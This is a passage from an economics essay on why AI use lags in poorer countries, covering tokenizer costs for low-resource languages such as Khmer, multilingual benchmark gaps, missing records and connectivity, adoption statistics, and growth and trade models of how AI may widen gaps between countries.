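| Khmer | 3.24 | 2.43 | 6.46 | 6.27 | 14.32 |

French has its lowest premium on the French company's tokenizer, and Chinese has its lowest on the two Chinese ones. The theory of inappropriate technology predicts this pattern, which poverty can't explain.

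Serval also trained several small tokenizers on English and French text, changing only the share of French. The French premium fell from about 1.8 with no French in the sample to 1.17 when a quarter of the sample was French. Raising the French share from a quarter to three-quarters saved few French tokens and added 3.8% to the English token count. A modest amount of text in a language therefore seems to remove most of its premium, although a commercial tokenizer has to divide its vocabulary among many languages.

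Some developers have already made large improvements. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) reports that the tokenizer for Google's Gemma 4 needs about a third as many tokens as GPT-5's for the same Amharic text. It also reports that GPT-5's tokenizer uses 7.4 times as many tokens per word for Amharic as for English. That ratio overstates the extra cost of using Amharic, which usually needs fewer words than English to say the same thing.

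Companies charge by the token, so a high premium raises the fee. In the earlier invoice example, a frontier model broke even at a wage of $1.08 an hour. If the invoices were in Khmer, and OpenAI's newest model split Khmer into tokens as GPT-5 did, the break-even wage would be about $3.50 an hour. For the small model, it would rise from about one cent an hour to four, which hardly matters.

Even with cheaper tokens, an answer in Khmer takes about three times as long as the same answer in English, because a model writes one token at a time and Khmer needs about three times as many. The model can also process only a limited number of tokens at once, so it can handle only about a third as much text in Khmer as in English. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) proposes adding tokens to an already trained model for characters that it would otherwise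 split. In tests on 12 languages with a small Llama model, the model's internal state after processing the shorter token sequence was often similar to its state after processing the original, a sign that the shorter version conveyed much the same meaning.

### How much worse the answers are

A model can answer poorly even in a language that needs few extra tokens. Wolof's token premium is fairly low because it uses the Latin alphabet, but GPT-4o, a 2024 model, averaged 37% on three tests in Wolof, compared with 59% in Amharic and 74% in Swahili. Across 15 African languages, Somide found no significant relationship between token premiums and GPT-4o's accuracy, but Serval cites research by Lundin and others in which languages with more tokens per word tended to get less accurate answers.

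Newer models still do worse outside English. In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) translated a test of AI agents into ten languages. The agents had to carry out tasks on a simulated phone, using apps such as email and a calendar. All seven agents scored lower in these languages than in English, by 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points on average. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest gap, and a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family had the largest. Within the Qwen family, however, larger models did not consistently have smaller gaps.

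The researchers estimate that faulty translation and grading account for about 45% of this gap, and the agents' mistakes for the other 55%. Some of those mistakes occurred because Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian often don't mark whether a noun is singular or plural, so an agent might delete several emails when the user meant one. These languages have far more digital text than Hausa or Wolof, so the test probably understates the problem for low-resource languages.

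*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, a 2026 study, had models translate text through a series of languages and back, and an AI judge scored the results. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 93.0 with high-resource languages and 79.4 with low-resource ones. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B fell from 79.0 to 27.8, and Nvidia's small Nemotron-3-Nano scored 8.3 with low-resource languages. A low-wage firm often has good reason to choose a small model, but in a low-resource language it may have to pay for a better one.

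The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that older models such as GPT-4.1 did notably worse at translating into African languages than at tasks that mainly required understanding them. A model may therefore answer a farmer's Hausa question sensibly in English but clumsily in Hausa. Dialects cause further problems. The World Bank describes a study in which replacing one key word of formal Arabic with its Egyptian equivalent cut a leading model's accuracy from 94% to about 65%.

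These tests compare languages within the same model, so poverty can't explain the gaps in the scores. But the tests don't measure how many people give up on AI as a result.

### Whether language keeps people from using AI

Misra and colleagues at Microsoft compared AI use across 147 countries and territories, which they classed by how much digital text exists in each one's main language. In 2025, 9.9% of working-age people used AI in countries whose main language has little digital text, compared with 21.3% in the others.

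Many of the low-resource countries are also poor, so the researchers adjusted for GDP per person, access to electricity and the internet, and the age of the population. They also gave more weight to comparison countries that resembled the low-resource ones. After these adjustments, the gap attributed to language was 2.1 percentage points. On that estimate, removing the language barrier would raise the share of people in low-resource countries who use AI from 10% to about 12.1%. That would be roughly 20% more users, but it would close less than a fifth of the original 11.4-point gap.

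The estimate is fragile. Four statistical methods gave similar results, between 1.7 and 2.3 points, but for two of them the margin of error includes zero. The weighting left the equivalent of only about 21 comparison countries. The study did not adjust for literacy or schooling, which also affect whether people can use a chatbot. It also gave each country a single language label, and some labels are odd. Benin is labeled high-resource and Côte d'Ivoire low-resource, although both are West African countries where French is the official language.

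Another Microsoft study, *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026), sampled 686,722 conversations with the company's free Copilot chatbot from April to September 2024. The 54,841 users had each returned to it several times. In Africa and Asia, the share of users who wrote mainly in English was far higher than the share of English speakers in the population, and African languages were almost absent.

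People rarely used AI in a language other than English unless models scored above about 65% in that language on a standard test of knowledge and reasoning. Models averaged 41% in the five African languages with scores. People may have switched to English because it worked better, or the first users may have been mostly educated people who would have written in English anyway. In either case, someone in Accra who speaks only Twi can't switch to English as a bilingual teacher there can.

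What people used the chatbot for also varied with their country's income. Schoolwork was the most common use in most countries. Users in poorer countries were more likely to use the chatbot mainly for schoolwork, while leisure use was more common in richer countries. This partly supports the view that AI meets a need for expertise in poorer countries, but students may just have been the first to try it there. Daepp and Slaughter note that models have become much better at other languages since 2024, so both patterns may have changed.

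### Models trained on other people's patients

Medical data can be mismatched even when everyone speaks the same language. In an example described by the World Bank, a group affiliated with Oxford University trained a model on British emergency-department records to identify patients likely to have COVID-19. When the group tried it on data from two hospitals in Vietnam, its performance fell sharply because the patients and their diseases were so different (Yang et al., 2024).

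This can happen in two main ways. The first is that the disease is rarer or more common in the new place. Suppose a model catches 90% of ill patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. If 200 of every 1,000 patients are ill, it flags 180 of them and 80 healthy people, so 69% of its warnings are right. If only 20 are ill, it flags 18 of them and 98 healthy people, so only 16% of its warnings are right. A hospital can correct for this fairly easily by counting its own cases and adjusting the model's threshold for giving a warning.

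The same signs can also mean different things in different countries. A model trained in Britain might learn that fever with a low platelet count points to a particular infection, but in Vietnam dengue is common and causes both. The model needs examples of local patients to learn the difference, so changing its threshold won't help here.

Chat assistants depend less on data from any one hospital because their training text includes medical writing from many countries. They can still give advice suited to a clinic in a rich country, such as recommending a scan that patients can't get within a day's travel. A user can often fix this by describing the clinic, which is far easier than collecting thousands of records.

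In Thailand, an eye-screening tool from Google Health rejected more than 20% of nurses' photographs because the lighting was unlike that in its training images. When this happened, nurses went back to written histories and sent home patients who seemed unlikely to have the disease. The lighting problem was partly a mismatch between the tool and the clinics. Google could have trained the tool on darker photographs, or the clinics could have bought lamps. Uploads also took over a minute, compared with seconds in the laboratory, but the slow connection would have hampered any online service.

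### Shops and clinics without records

An AI system can act only on information recorded in a form it can read, a condition sometimes called digital legibility. Rawat, He and colleagues (2026) observe in *Next-Billion AI Index* that AI spreads in high-income markets partly through office software and data systems that firms already have. In India and much of Africa, many people work in informal businesses that have neither.

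An AI assistant that tells shopkeepers what to reorder would need a record of their sales. A supermarket's tills already produce one at no extra cost, but a kiosk owner who tracks stock from memory would have to enter each sale. At 100 sales a day and ten seconds each, that takes about 17 minutes a day. If the owner's time is worth $1.50 an hour and the kiosk opens 26 days a month, the work costs about $11 a month, more than twice the launch price of OpenAI's basic plan in India. The assistant would have to predict demand very well to justify the effort.

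The World Bank finds that management information systems are widespread in countries at every income level, but that poor or missing data are still the most common barrier to using AI in government. Buenos Aires had the documents it needed for a WhatsApp chatbot that helps people with more than 1,300 official procedures. The chatbot finds the relevant documents and gives them to a language model along with the question. A city whose procedures exist mainly in clerks' memories would have to write them down first.

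AI itself makes records easier to create. Speech recognition from Meta now covers more than 1,600 languages, and models can transcribe a photograph of a handwritten ledger, so the kiosk owner could take a picture at closing time instead of typing. That removes much of the work for people who already write things down. It can't recover last year's sales if nobody recorded them, and some traders may prefer not to keep records that a tax inspector could read.

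### Connections, phones and power

About 2 billion people are still offline, according to the United Nations telecommunications agency, ITU (2026). Its latest figures show how far apart the richest and poorest countries are:

| | High-income countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| People who use the internet | 93% | 32% |
| People aged ten and over who own a mobile phone | Over 95% | 57% |
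| People within reach of a 5G signal | 86% | 4% |
| Monthly data per mobile broadband subscription | 20 GB | 3.4 GB |

Many phones in low-income countries can't run apps. The World Bank reports that smartphone use is far from universal in these countries, and that less than half of the people there have electricity. Both poverty and pricing policy limit access to electricity. Governments often make utilities sell power to rural households below cost and are slow to reimburse them, so the utilities lose money on every extra unit they sell and ration supply.

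Most people without mobile internet live within range of a signal. The World Bank estimates that 3.1 billion people are covered but offline, compared with 300 million who have no coverage. Price is one reason they stay offline. According to ITU, a basic mobile data plan costs 6.1% of average income in the typical least developed country, five times the global median of 1.2% and three times the 2% affordability standard.

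With cloud access, the model runs on the provider's computers, so the user avoids the most expensive requirements: advanced chips, a data centre and the electricity to run them. The user still needs a charged device and a working connection for every request. The study of teachers in Sierra Leone found that the data cost of text is small. Photographs, live speech and video use far more data.

A small model running on a local computer works when the network is down, but it needs a better device and more electricity on site than a model accessed over the internet. Small models also tend to be weakest in low-resource languages. A rural school with an unreliable connection may therefore have to accept either interruptions or a less capable model.

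A different design can reduce some of these requirements. In low-income countries, many more people own a phone than use the internet, and a service that works by text message or voice call can reach a basic phone, as PROMPTS, the Kenyan service for new mothers, already does. The World Bank calls such tools "small AI". An app that runs only on smartphones is a mismatch for people with basic phones, because the same model could answer them by text or call. For the 43% who own no phone, the obstacle is poverty, and AI will reach them only through someone who has one, such as a nurse or teacher.

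## How far AI use in poorer countries lags, and why

The argument's third premise is that people use AI less, and get less from it, where conditions differ from those of its inventors. Usage data clearly show that people in poorer countries use AI less, but estimates of the gap vary widely because each source counts something different.

| Measure | Richer countries | Poorer countries |
|---|---|---|
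| Internet users who use ChatGPT, April 2025 | Nearly 25% in high-income countries | 5.8% in upper-middle-income, 4.7% in lower-middle-income and 0.7% in low-income countries |
| People aged 15–64 who use any generative AI, April–June 2026 | 28.8% in the Global North | 16.2% in the Global South |
| Use of Claude relative to population, 2025 (1 = in proportion) | 4.6 in Singapore, 2.9 in Canada | 0.36 in Indonesia, 0.27 in India, 0.2 in Nigeria |
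| Formal firms with five or more workers that use a chatbot, 2026 | 34% in the United States | 20% on average in six middle-income countries |

The World Bank estimated ChatGPT use from visits to the website. It counted internet addresses, so someone who uses ChatGPT at home and at work may count twice, which probably inflates the figure for rich countries. The data also miss much of China's traffic, which lowers the figure for upper-middle-income countries. The percentages are shares of internet users, and a much smaller share of people in low-income countries use the internet. Combined with the ITU's figures for internet use, they imply that about 23% of all people in high-income countries use ChatGPT, compared with 0.2% in low-income countries, a gap of roughly a hundredfold.

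Microsoft's estimates cover all generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or code. IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the latest figures. Microsoft bases its estimates on anonymised data from its own software, adjusted for the devices and internet access in each country. The estimates are less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). The gap looks much smaller in Microsoft's estimates partly because the Global South includes far richer countries as well as low-income ones.

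The United States is home to most of the leading AI companies but ranks 21st on Microsoft's measure of AI use, at 33.0%, about half of Singapore's 64.3%. Living in the country where these companies are based evidently matters less for AI use than living somewhere rich and well connected.

Anthropic divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age people, and found that 1% higher GDP per person went with 0.7% more use. At that rate, a country with a tenth of another's income would use Claude about a fifth as much per person. But Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, finds that the relationship doesn't hold among middle-income countries, where much of the world lives, so something other than income must explain why some of those countries use Claude more than others.

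### Growing quickly from a low base

Microsoft and OpenAI seem to disagree about whether poorer countries are catching up. Microsoft (2026) reports that 22.9% of people in the Global North and 13.1% in the Global South used AI in the first half of 2025, and that the gap widened from 9.8 percentage points then to 12.6 by the second quarter of 2026. But use grew by about a quarter in both groups, so the North's rate remained nearly 1.8 times the South's.

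OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* says the gap is closing, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that the number of weekly users has grown fastest in less developed countries, relative to July 2023. Both companies can be right. If use rises from 1% to 4% in one country and from 20% to 40% in another, use has grown faster in the first country, but that country is now 36 percentage points behind instead of 19.

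A more basic limitation of OpenAI's comparison is that it ranks countries by messages per person without publishing the rates. A country can climb the ranking while falling further behind the leaders. Both poor and rich countries climbed in the first quarter of 2026, including Haiti, which rose from 91st to 82nd, and Japan, which rose from 43rd to 35th.

ChatGPT has still spread much faster than the internet did, according to the World Bank, because it could spread among people who were already online, without waiting for new cables, masts and computers. This explains why AI quickly reached middle-income countries but has barely reached low-income ones, where most people are offline.

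### Which firms keep up with American ones

The World Bank also reports that AI adoption among firms in developing countries has surged to match the American rate. The results of its 2026 survey of firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand were more mixed.

| Firms that use AI | United States | Six surveyed countries |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, firms with 5–19 workers | 24% | 17% |
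| Chatbot, firms with 20 or more | 51% | 27% |
| Agents or automated processes, firms with 5–19 workers | 14% | 8% |
| Agents or automated processes, firms with 20 or more | 42% | 14% |

How far AI use in poorer countries lags behind the United States depends on which firms and which uses are compared. Small firms in the six countries are not far behind small American firms, but larger firms are a long way behind large American ones, especially in using AI to carry out whole processes. These larger firms use AI about as much as small American firms do.

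Chatbots can spread among small firms because they require little more than a phone. In Nigeria, 21% of firms that keep their records mainly by hand use AI in some form, mostly chatbots on a phone.

Neither the small gap nor the large one is good evidence about the poorest workers. All six countries are middle-income, and the survey covers only formal firms with at least five workers. In low- and lower-middle-income countries, more than half of workers are self-employed and almost 90% work in businesses with fewer than ten people. Very few people in a country could be using chatbots even if many of its formal firms do.

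However, some poorer countries also make advanced use of AI. OpenAI lists Vietnam and Pakistan among the leading users of its agentic tools. Programmers may account for much of this, since Anthropic finds that coding makes up a larger share of Claude use in countries that use it less.

### How researchers measure exposure

People have less reason to use AI if it can't help with their work. AI exposure is the share of the work in a job or an economy that AI could do or assist with, whether or not anyone uses it. Exposure is high for a clerk who answers letters all day and low for a farm worker who weeds all day.

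Researchers measure an occupation's exposure to AI by dividing it into tasks and judging how much of each task AI could do. The International Labour Organization (ILO) started with a Polish database of 29,753 tasks because the international list of occupations wasn't detailed enough. It asked 1,640 workers to rate a sample of 2,861 tasks, had experts review the ratings, and trained a model to predict scores for the rest. Each occupation's score is the average of its task scores, between 0 and 1.

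Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, combined these scores with employment statistics from 141 countries. A country's exposure is

n = Σ (share of workers in occupation j × exposure of occupation j)

where the sum covers 40 groups of occupations. The table below applies the formula to just three groups. The employment shares are real, but the scores are invented: 0.40 for office and professional work, 0.12 for farming and 0.20 for everything else.

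| | Office and professional | Farming | Other | National exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61% | 0.4% | 39% | 0.32 |
| India | 14% | 35% | 51% | 0.20 |
| Mozambique | 5% | 73% | 22% | 0.15 |

In the full study, exposure ranges from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg, which has an unusually large finance industry. The share of workers in white-collar jobs accounts alone for 91% of the variation between countries. The study has no figures for China, Canada or Saudi Arabia.

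National exposure predicts AI use well. Among the countries studied, exposure that is 0.10 higher goes with 12 times as much use of Claude per person and, on Microsoft's measure, a share of people using AI that is about 20 percentage points higher. Exposure can't be the only cause of such large differences, because going from 0.20 to 0.30 means only that AI could help with 50% more work. Countries with more exposed jobs also have higher incomes, more computers and better internet connections.

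Murugan and colleagues found that exposure adds almost nothing to predictions of AI use once income and the white-collar share are known. Exposure may still matter, but income and the white-collar share together account for 93% of the differences in exposure, so comparing countries can't show which of the three matters.

The World Bank (2026) estimates that 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries are at risk of automation by AI, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. But it estimates that AI could make workers meaningfully more productive in 16.2% of jobs in the poorer group, close to the 18.7% in the richer one. A shortage of jobs that AI could help with therefore explains little of the gap in AI use between the two groups as a whole.

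These figures are all based on the assumption that workers in the same occupation do the same tasks everywhere. A clerk in Maputo who fills in paper ledgers gets the same exposure score as a clerk in Warsaw who works in spreadsheets. If many office jobs in poorer countries involve little computer work, the ILO's scores overstate how much of the work in those jobs today's AI could help with.

### Breaking down the gap

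According to the World Bank, an internet user in a high-income country is 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as one in a low-income country, but exposure is only three times as high. Together with the difference in internet access, these figures give a rough breakdown of the hundredfold gap in use per person.

| Cause | Factor |
|---|---|
| Fewer people use the internet | 2.9 |
| Jobs are less exposed to AI | 3 |
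| Everything else | 12 |
| All causes multiplied together | About 100 |

The breakdown assumes that three times the exposure would produce three times the use. This may overstate the effect of exposure, because not all use depends on jobs. Anthropic (2026) finds that the share of Claude use for coursework is highest in the poorest countries, and a student can use AI for an essay whatever jobs the country has. Internet users in low-income countries are also probably better educated than other people there and more likely to have an exposed job. But exposure would explain more than a factor of three if clerks in these countries work mostly on paper.

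The remaining factor of 12 covers price, language, skills, management, the quality of infrastructure and any mismatch in AI's design. Most of these are what economists call complements, things AI needs around it to be useful.

Subscription prices can't explain much of this gap, because ChatGPT has a free plan and the people in the comparison are already online. But mobile data is expensive, and people who buy it in small amounts may not want to use it up experimenting with AI. Price probably matters more for firms. They need paid plans to automate whole processes, and where wages are low, automation may save them less than it costs.

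Language seems to explain only a small part of the lag. The estimate by Misra and colleagues implies that removing the language barrier would raise AI use in countries with low-resource languages by about a fifth. If the same were true of low-income countries, the factor of 12 would fall to 10. But the estimate is fragile, and it assumes everything else stays the same. AI that handles spoken Hausa better, for instance, might bring in people who can't read, which a study based on today's users would not capture.

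Infrastructure still limits AI use after people get online. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* reports that about 23% of formal firms in India use some form of AI, compared with 43% in the United States. According to the report, access to the technology is no longer the biggest obstacle, and unreliable electricity, slow broadband and gaps in adult literacy hold firms back.

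Management appears to matter too. In the six-country survey, firms with better-than-median management practices were 17 percentage points more likely to use AI, a large difference given that only about a fifth of firms use a chatbot. Exporters and firms that had recently introduced new products also used it more. Better-run firms may be quicker to try anything new, so the survey can't show that improving management would raise AI use.

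Two studies that the World Bank describes provide stronger evidence that a lack of knowledge holds firms back. In one, teaching start-ups in an accelerator programme how other firms had used AI successfully raised adoption by 44%. In the other, a Czech programme that combined training, learning from other firms and trying out AI tools raised it by 26%. Neither programme redesigned the AI for its users, so the firms had been passing up tools that already suited them. But Czechia is a high-income country, and some of the start-ups were in high-income countries too. Lack of knowledge explains the gap between countries only if it is more common in poorer ones.

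### What firms name as obstacles

According to the World Bank, firms mainly cite lack of knowledge and high cost as barriers to using AI, while governments in developing countries more often cite a lack of skills and connectivity for public-facing services and poor data for internal work. Governments in the poorer of these countries also complain that AI tools for public services lack support for local languages.

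These answers are hard to sort into causes. A shopkeeper who calls an AI subscription too expensive may be short of cash, which is a credit problem, or may have worked out that the tool saves too little time to be worth the fee at local wages, which is a mismatch between the tool and the local economy. A manager who doesn't know what AI could do for the firm may need training, or may never have seen a product made for that kind of business. To tell these causes apart, a survey would have to ask what the firm would do with a loan, a course or a different product.

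### Separating design from poverty

No study has separated the effect of mismatched design on AI use from the effects of price, infrastructure, skills and management. Misra and colleagues come closest, but they consider only language and compare whole countries.

Adjusting such a comparison for exposure can hide a mismatch. Farming has a low exposure score because today's AI does little of a farmer's work. This is partly because machines that weed or harvest are harder to build than software that writes. But the theory of directed technical change also predicts that inventors will neglect small farms because they pay little. If that neglect is why AI does so little for farmers, lower exposure results from mismatched design and is not an alternative explanation for low use.

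As with crops, a better study would compare different uses of AI within the same country. Suppose that for every 100 people, Americans send 20 messages a month about programming and 10 about legal problems, while Kenyans send 2 and 0.5. Poverty, power cuts and data prices should reduce both uses by about the same proportion. Kenyans send a tenth as many programming messages as Americans, so they should send about 1 legal message. They send half that, perhaps because the AI knows American law better than Kenyan law.

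With many countries and tasks, researchers could estimate

log(use of AI for task t in country c) = country effect + task effect − β · mismatch

Mismatch is how much worse a model scores on the local version of a task than on the American version. The country effect covers whatever makes people in a country use AI less for all tasks, and the task effect covers how useful AI is for a task in every country. A β near zero would mean that mismatch hardly affects use. AI companies already have most of the data needed to estimate β, since they know roughly where their users are and can classify what those users ask about.

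The example also shows what could go wrong, because most Kenyans settle disputes outside the formal courts and may ask fewer legal questions however good the answers are. Researchers could address this by tracking use over time, as Moscona and Sastry did when new crop research centres opened. A new model may be much better than the last one in Amharic but only slightly better in Swahili. If use then rises faster in Amharic, while incomes and electricity in both places stay about the same, the old model's poor fit had probably been keeping people from using it.

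Researchers could get a clearer answer from a smaller-scale experiment with shopkeepers. They could randomly give some a standard AI assistant and others a version adapted to local languages, prices and taxes, then give a random half of each group free mobile data and training. Comparing use of the two assistants among shopkeepers who got this help would measure the effect of mismatch. Comparing use with and without the help would measure how much data and training matter. If the adapted assistant raised use only among those who also got the help, neither cause alone would explain the lag.

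## What the mismatch does to inequality between and within countries

People in poorer countries use AI much less. In the growth model of Acemoglu and colleagues, badly matched technology lowers a country's income relative to the richest countries but does not permanently slow its growth, so the gap in AI use need not make poorer countries' incomes fall ever further behind.

### Further behind, but growing as fast

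Firms in the model pay to adopt techniques from the frontier, and adoption is easier the further behind a country is. A country that grew more slowly than the frontier for long would end up with so much to copy that its growth would recover. A country that grew faster would run short of things to copy. Each country therefore settles at a fixed fraction of the frontier's technology and income:

q* = [θβπ / (Γ(ρ + g))]^(1/ε)

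- q* is the country's long-run income per person as a fraction of the frontier's.
- θ is absorptive capacity.
- β is the chance that a firm keeps its profits instead of losing them to seizure or corruption.
- π is the profit from each technique.
- Γ is the cost of a unit of effort spent on adoption.
- ρ is the rate at which people discount the future.
- g is the frontier's growth rate.
- ε measures how quickly adoption gets harder as the country catches up.

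This version of the formula leaves out mismatch. A mismatch that reduces the inflow of usable techniques has the same effect on q* as an equal cut in θ.

To draw a diagram, Acemoglu and colleagues set θ at 0.02, Γ at 1, ρ at 0.01, g at 0.015, ε at 1.1 and βπ at 0.65, which gives a q* of about 0.55. If mismatch cut the inflow of usable techniques by a fifth, a figure chosen only for illustration, q* would fall to about 0.45 and the country would end up 18% poorer than it would have been. With the frontier growing at 1.5% a year, the country would be about 53 years behind instead of about 40.

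The fall would take decades. With the same values, the country falls halfway to its new position in roughly 19 years, and its growth at first drops from 1.5% to about 0.8% a year. Someone looking at ten years of data could easily mistake this for a permanent slowdown.

The size of the loss depends on ε. If ε were half as large, the same cut would cost the country a third of its income. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that ε might be lower than it seems because being far behind may itself make frontier technology fit worse. A country without digital records, for example, has more AI tools left to adopt but can use fewer of them. The formula also leaves out the possibility that mismatch makes a technique less productive even after a firm has adopted it.

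Acemoglu and colleagues warn that AI "could serve to widen income and technology gaps between nations". The model makes this warning precise, but the size of the effect is unknown because nobody has estimated how much mismatch slows the adoption of AI.

### When the frontier speeds up

Because g is in the denominator, faster growth at the frontier also leaves other countries further behind. If AI raised g from 1.5% to 4.5% and nothing else changed, q* would fall from 0.55 to 0.27, a much bigger loss than in the mismatch example. To keep its position, the country would need 2.2 times as much absorptive capacity. AI might provide some of that capacity, since a factory manager can ask it how to run an unfamiliar machine. In this model, a poorer country's position depends heavily on whether AI speeds up copying as much as it speeds up invention.

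A simpler model treats the problem as a delay. In 1800, income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's, and today it is about a twenty-fifth, because industrial growth began in Britain and spread slowly. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), a study from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, applies the same reasoning to AI.

In the study's model, a firm gives a task to a machine as soon as the machine costs less than a person. Machines get steadily cheaper, so firms automate more tasks every year. Rich countries automate each task first because their labour is expensive. Poorer countries follow the same path D years later. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, derives the delay:

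D = h · log₂(cost disadvantage)

Here h is the number of years machine costs take to halve. The cost disadvantage is how many times higher the cost of machines relative to labour is in the poorer country. If it is ten, and machine costs halve every three years, the delay is ten years. Labour cost here means the cost per task, not the wage. An accountant in Malawi may earn a thirtieth as much as one in Seattle but also process fewer accounts, so the gap in cost per account is smaller than the gap in wages.

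While rich countries grow at a constant rate, a fixed delay produces a fixed income gap. When their growth accelerates, the same delay produces a widening one. Let B be the number of percentage points that AI eventually adds to annual growth. Once both groups of countries receive the full boost,

income without the delay ÷ income with the delay = e^(B · D)

In Coefficient Giving's central scenario, rich countries automate everything within 15 years, and their growth rises from 2% to 18% a year. After 25 years, poorer countries' income would be 4.95 times as high without a ten-year delay as with one. This ratio does not measure the gap between rich and poor countries, which is already wide. Coefficient Giving estimates the present value of the lost income at about $1.2 quadrillion, eleven times annual world output.

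The ratio depends heavily on how fast AI makes rich countries grow:

| Growth that rich countries eventually reach | Ratio with a 5-year delay | Ratio with a 10-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 18% a year | 2.2 | 4.95 |
| 12.1% a year (AI automates 75% of remaining tasks) | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 7.7% a year (AI automates 50% of remaining tasks) | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 4.5% a year | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The last row is the most plausible for the near future if Moll and Imas (2026) are right. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, they expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively, but consider economic growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years and 4–5% a more reasonable baseline. A ten-year delay would then leave incomes in poorer countries about 22% lower than they could have been, which is still a large loss but similar in size to the one in the mismatch example.

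Ten years is also much too long a delay for software alone. If the cost of a given AI ability falls five- to tenfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a tenfold cost disadvantage disappears in about a year and a half at most. Coefficient Giving's longer delay depends on poorer countries having to buy robots, self-driving trucks and other machines, often at high interest rates. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that its conclusion matters much less if AI never automates physical work. In that case, poorer countries, which have many young people, could specialise in making goods for export.

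The ten-year figure has some historical support. Coefficient Giving cites research by the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, who found that computers, mobile phones and the internet reached poor countries six to eight years after rich ones. They also found a widening gap in how intensively countries use a technology once it arrives. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft of the study, thinks even a fixed delay is too optimistic, because many countries never finished adopting earlier technologies such as electricity.

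The two models differ on whether the gap eventually closes. In Latham-Proença's model, once both groups are growing at the same rate, the gap persists unless the boost from AI is temporary. If it is, the poorer countries would still be receiving their boost after the rich ones had slowed down, and would catch up within D years. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, countries that have fallen below their long-run position grow faster than the frontier because they have more to copy. Which model fits AI better depends on whether its benefits come mostly as knowledge, which people can copy cheaply, or as machines, which they have to buy.

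### Exports that AI makes less valuable

A country can lose from AI it never uses. Suppose a shirt takes an hour of sewing, wages are $20 an hour in America and $1 in Bangladesh, and shipping costs $2. American shops buy from Bangladesh because each shirt costs $3 instead of $20. If a robot in America can sew a shirt for $2.50, the Bangladeshi factory has to cut its wage to 50 cents or lose the order.

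Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, expect such losses to be widespread, because many poorer countries rely on cheap labour and natural resources, and AI is likely to reduce the need for both. These countries' terms of trade (the price of their exports relative to their imports) would then worsen. They warn that this could stop or reverse poorer countries' progress towards rich-country living standards. They add that China may have changed its economy enough to be among the winners.

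In their model of a resource exporter, a whole country can become poorer while the world gets richer. Suppose the world produces $100 trillion of goods a year, and owners of raw materials receive 20% of it, or $20 trillion. AI then helps manufacturers waste less, and the owners' share falls to 15%. If world output grows by 10%, they receive $16.5 trillion. World output would have to grow by a third for them to receive $20 trillion again.

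Coefficient Giving expects demand for raw materials to rise instead, because building robots and data centres takes metals and energy. Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge that data centres use a lot of electricity, but expect AI to reduce demand for resources overall. Both effects occur in the example, and the exporter's income rises only if output grows faster than the share shrinks. Very fast growth would therefore help a copper exporter such as Zambia while leaving garment makers worse off.

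A government can tax the people who gain from a technology and compensate those who lose, but only within its own borders. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore think some countries could end up poorer in absolute terms, even though the world as a whole would gain enough to make everyone better off.

*AI Meets Trade*, a study of the OECD and G20 economies, also finds that countries slow to adopt AI can still gain from it through trade, because they can import cheaper goods and services from countries that use it. Its central scenario projects that AI will add between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points to annual growth in income per person over the next decade. After ten years at these rates, income per person in the country that gained most would have risen by about 9% relative to the country that gained least. However, the OECD and G20 include almost none of the poorest countries, which have the least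 AI of their own.

These trade effects can occur even if AI is appropriate for poorer countries. The shirt factory loses its order because the robot works well in America, and would lose it even if the robot worked equally well in Bangladesh. A widening gap between countries would therefore not prove that AI is poorly suited to the poorer ones.

### Who collects the profits

AI might also narrow wage gaps between and within countries. Standard trade theory implies that if AI can do skilled work, skilled work becomes cheaper everywhere. Average wages would fall most in rich countries, where a larger share of workers are skilled. Unskilled workers would gain, because cheaper expertise would make their own work more valuable.

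The next example uses invented wages and profits. Twenty people live in a rich country, where 70% of workers are skilled, and eighty live in a poorer one, where 15% are. Before AI, skilled workers in both countries earn 4 and unskilled workers earn 1. AI lowers the skilled wage to 2, raises the unskilled wage to 1.5, and brings its owners a total profit of 60. Of these owners, 90% live in the rich country.

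| Income per person | Rich country | Poorer country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 3.10 | 1.45 | 2.1 |
| Wages after AI | 1.85 | 1.58 | 1.2 |
| Wages and AI profits after AI | 4.55 | 1.65 | 2.8 |

The income gap grows even though the wage gap nearly disappears. To keep the income ratio at 2.1, people in the poorer country would have to receive about a third of the profits from AI instead of a tenth.

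Skilled workers earn much more in rich countries than equally skilled people elsewhere, so wages would not converge as neatly as in the example. The example also assumes that AI replaces skilled workers. If AI mainly makes them more productive, as Björkegren thinks today's tools do, the rich country gains from both its workers' pay and its owners' profits.

Korinek and Stiglitz expect large profits from AI. Information technology tends to produce "superstar" firms, because serving another million customers costs little once a company has built the product. A few such firms, based in a few powerful countries, can serve the whole world. But competition has so far cut the price of AI quickly, and anyone can run an open-weight model without paying its developer. If that continues, more of the gain will go to users, including those in poorer countries, and less to owners. Chip makers and data-centre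 operators could still earn large profits, because hardware can't be downloaded the way an open-weight model can.

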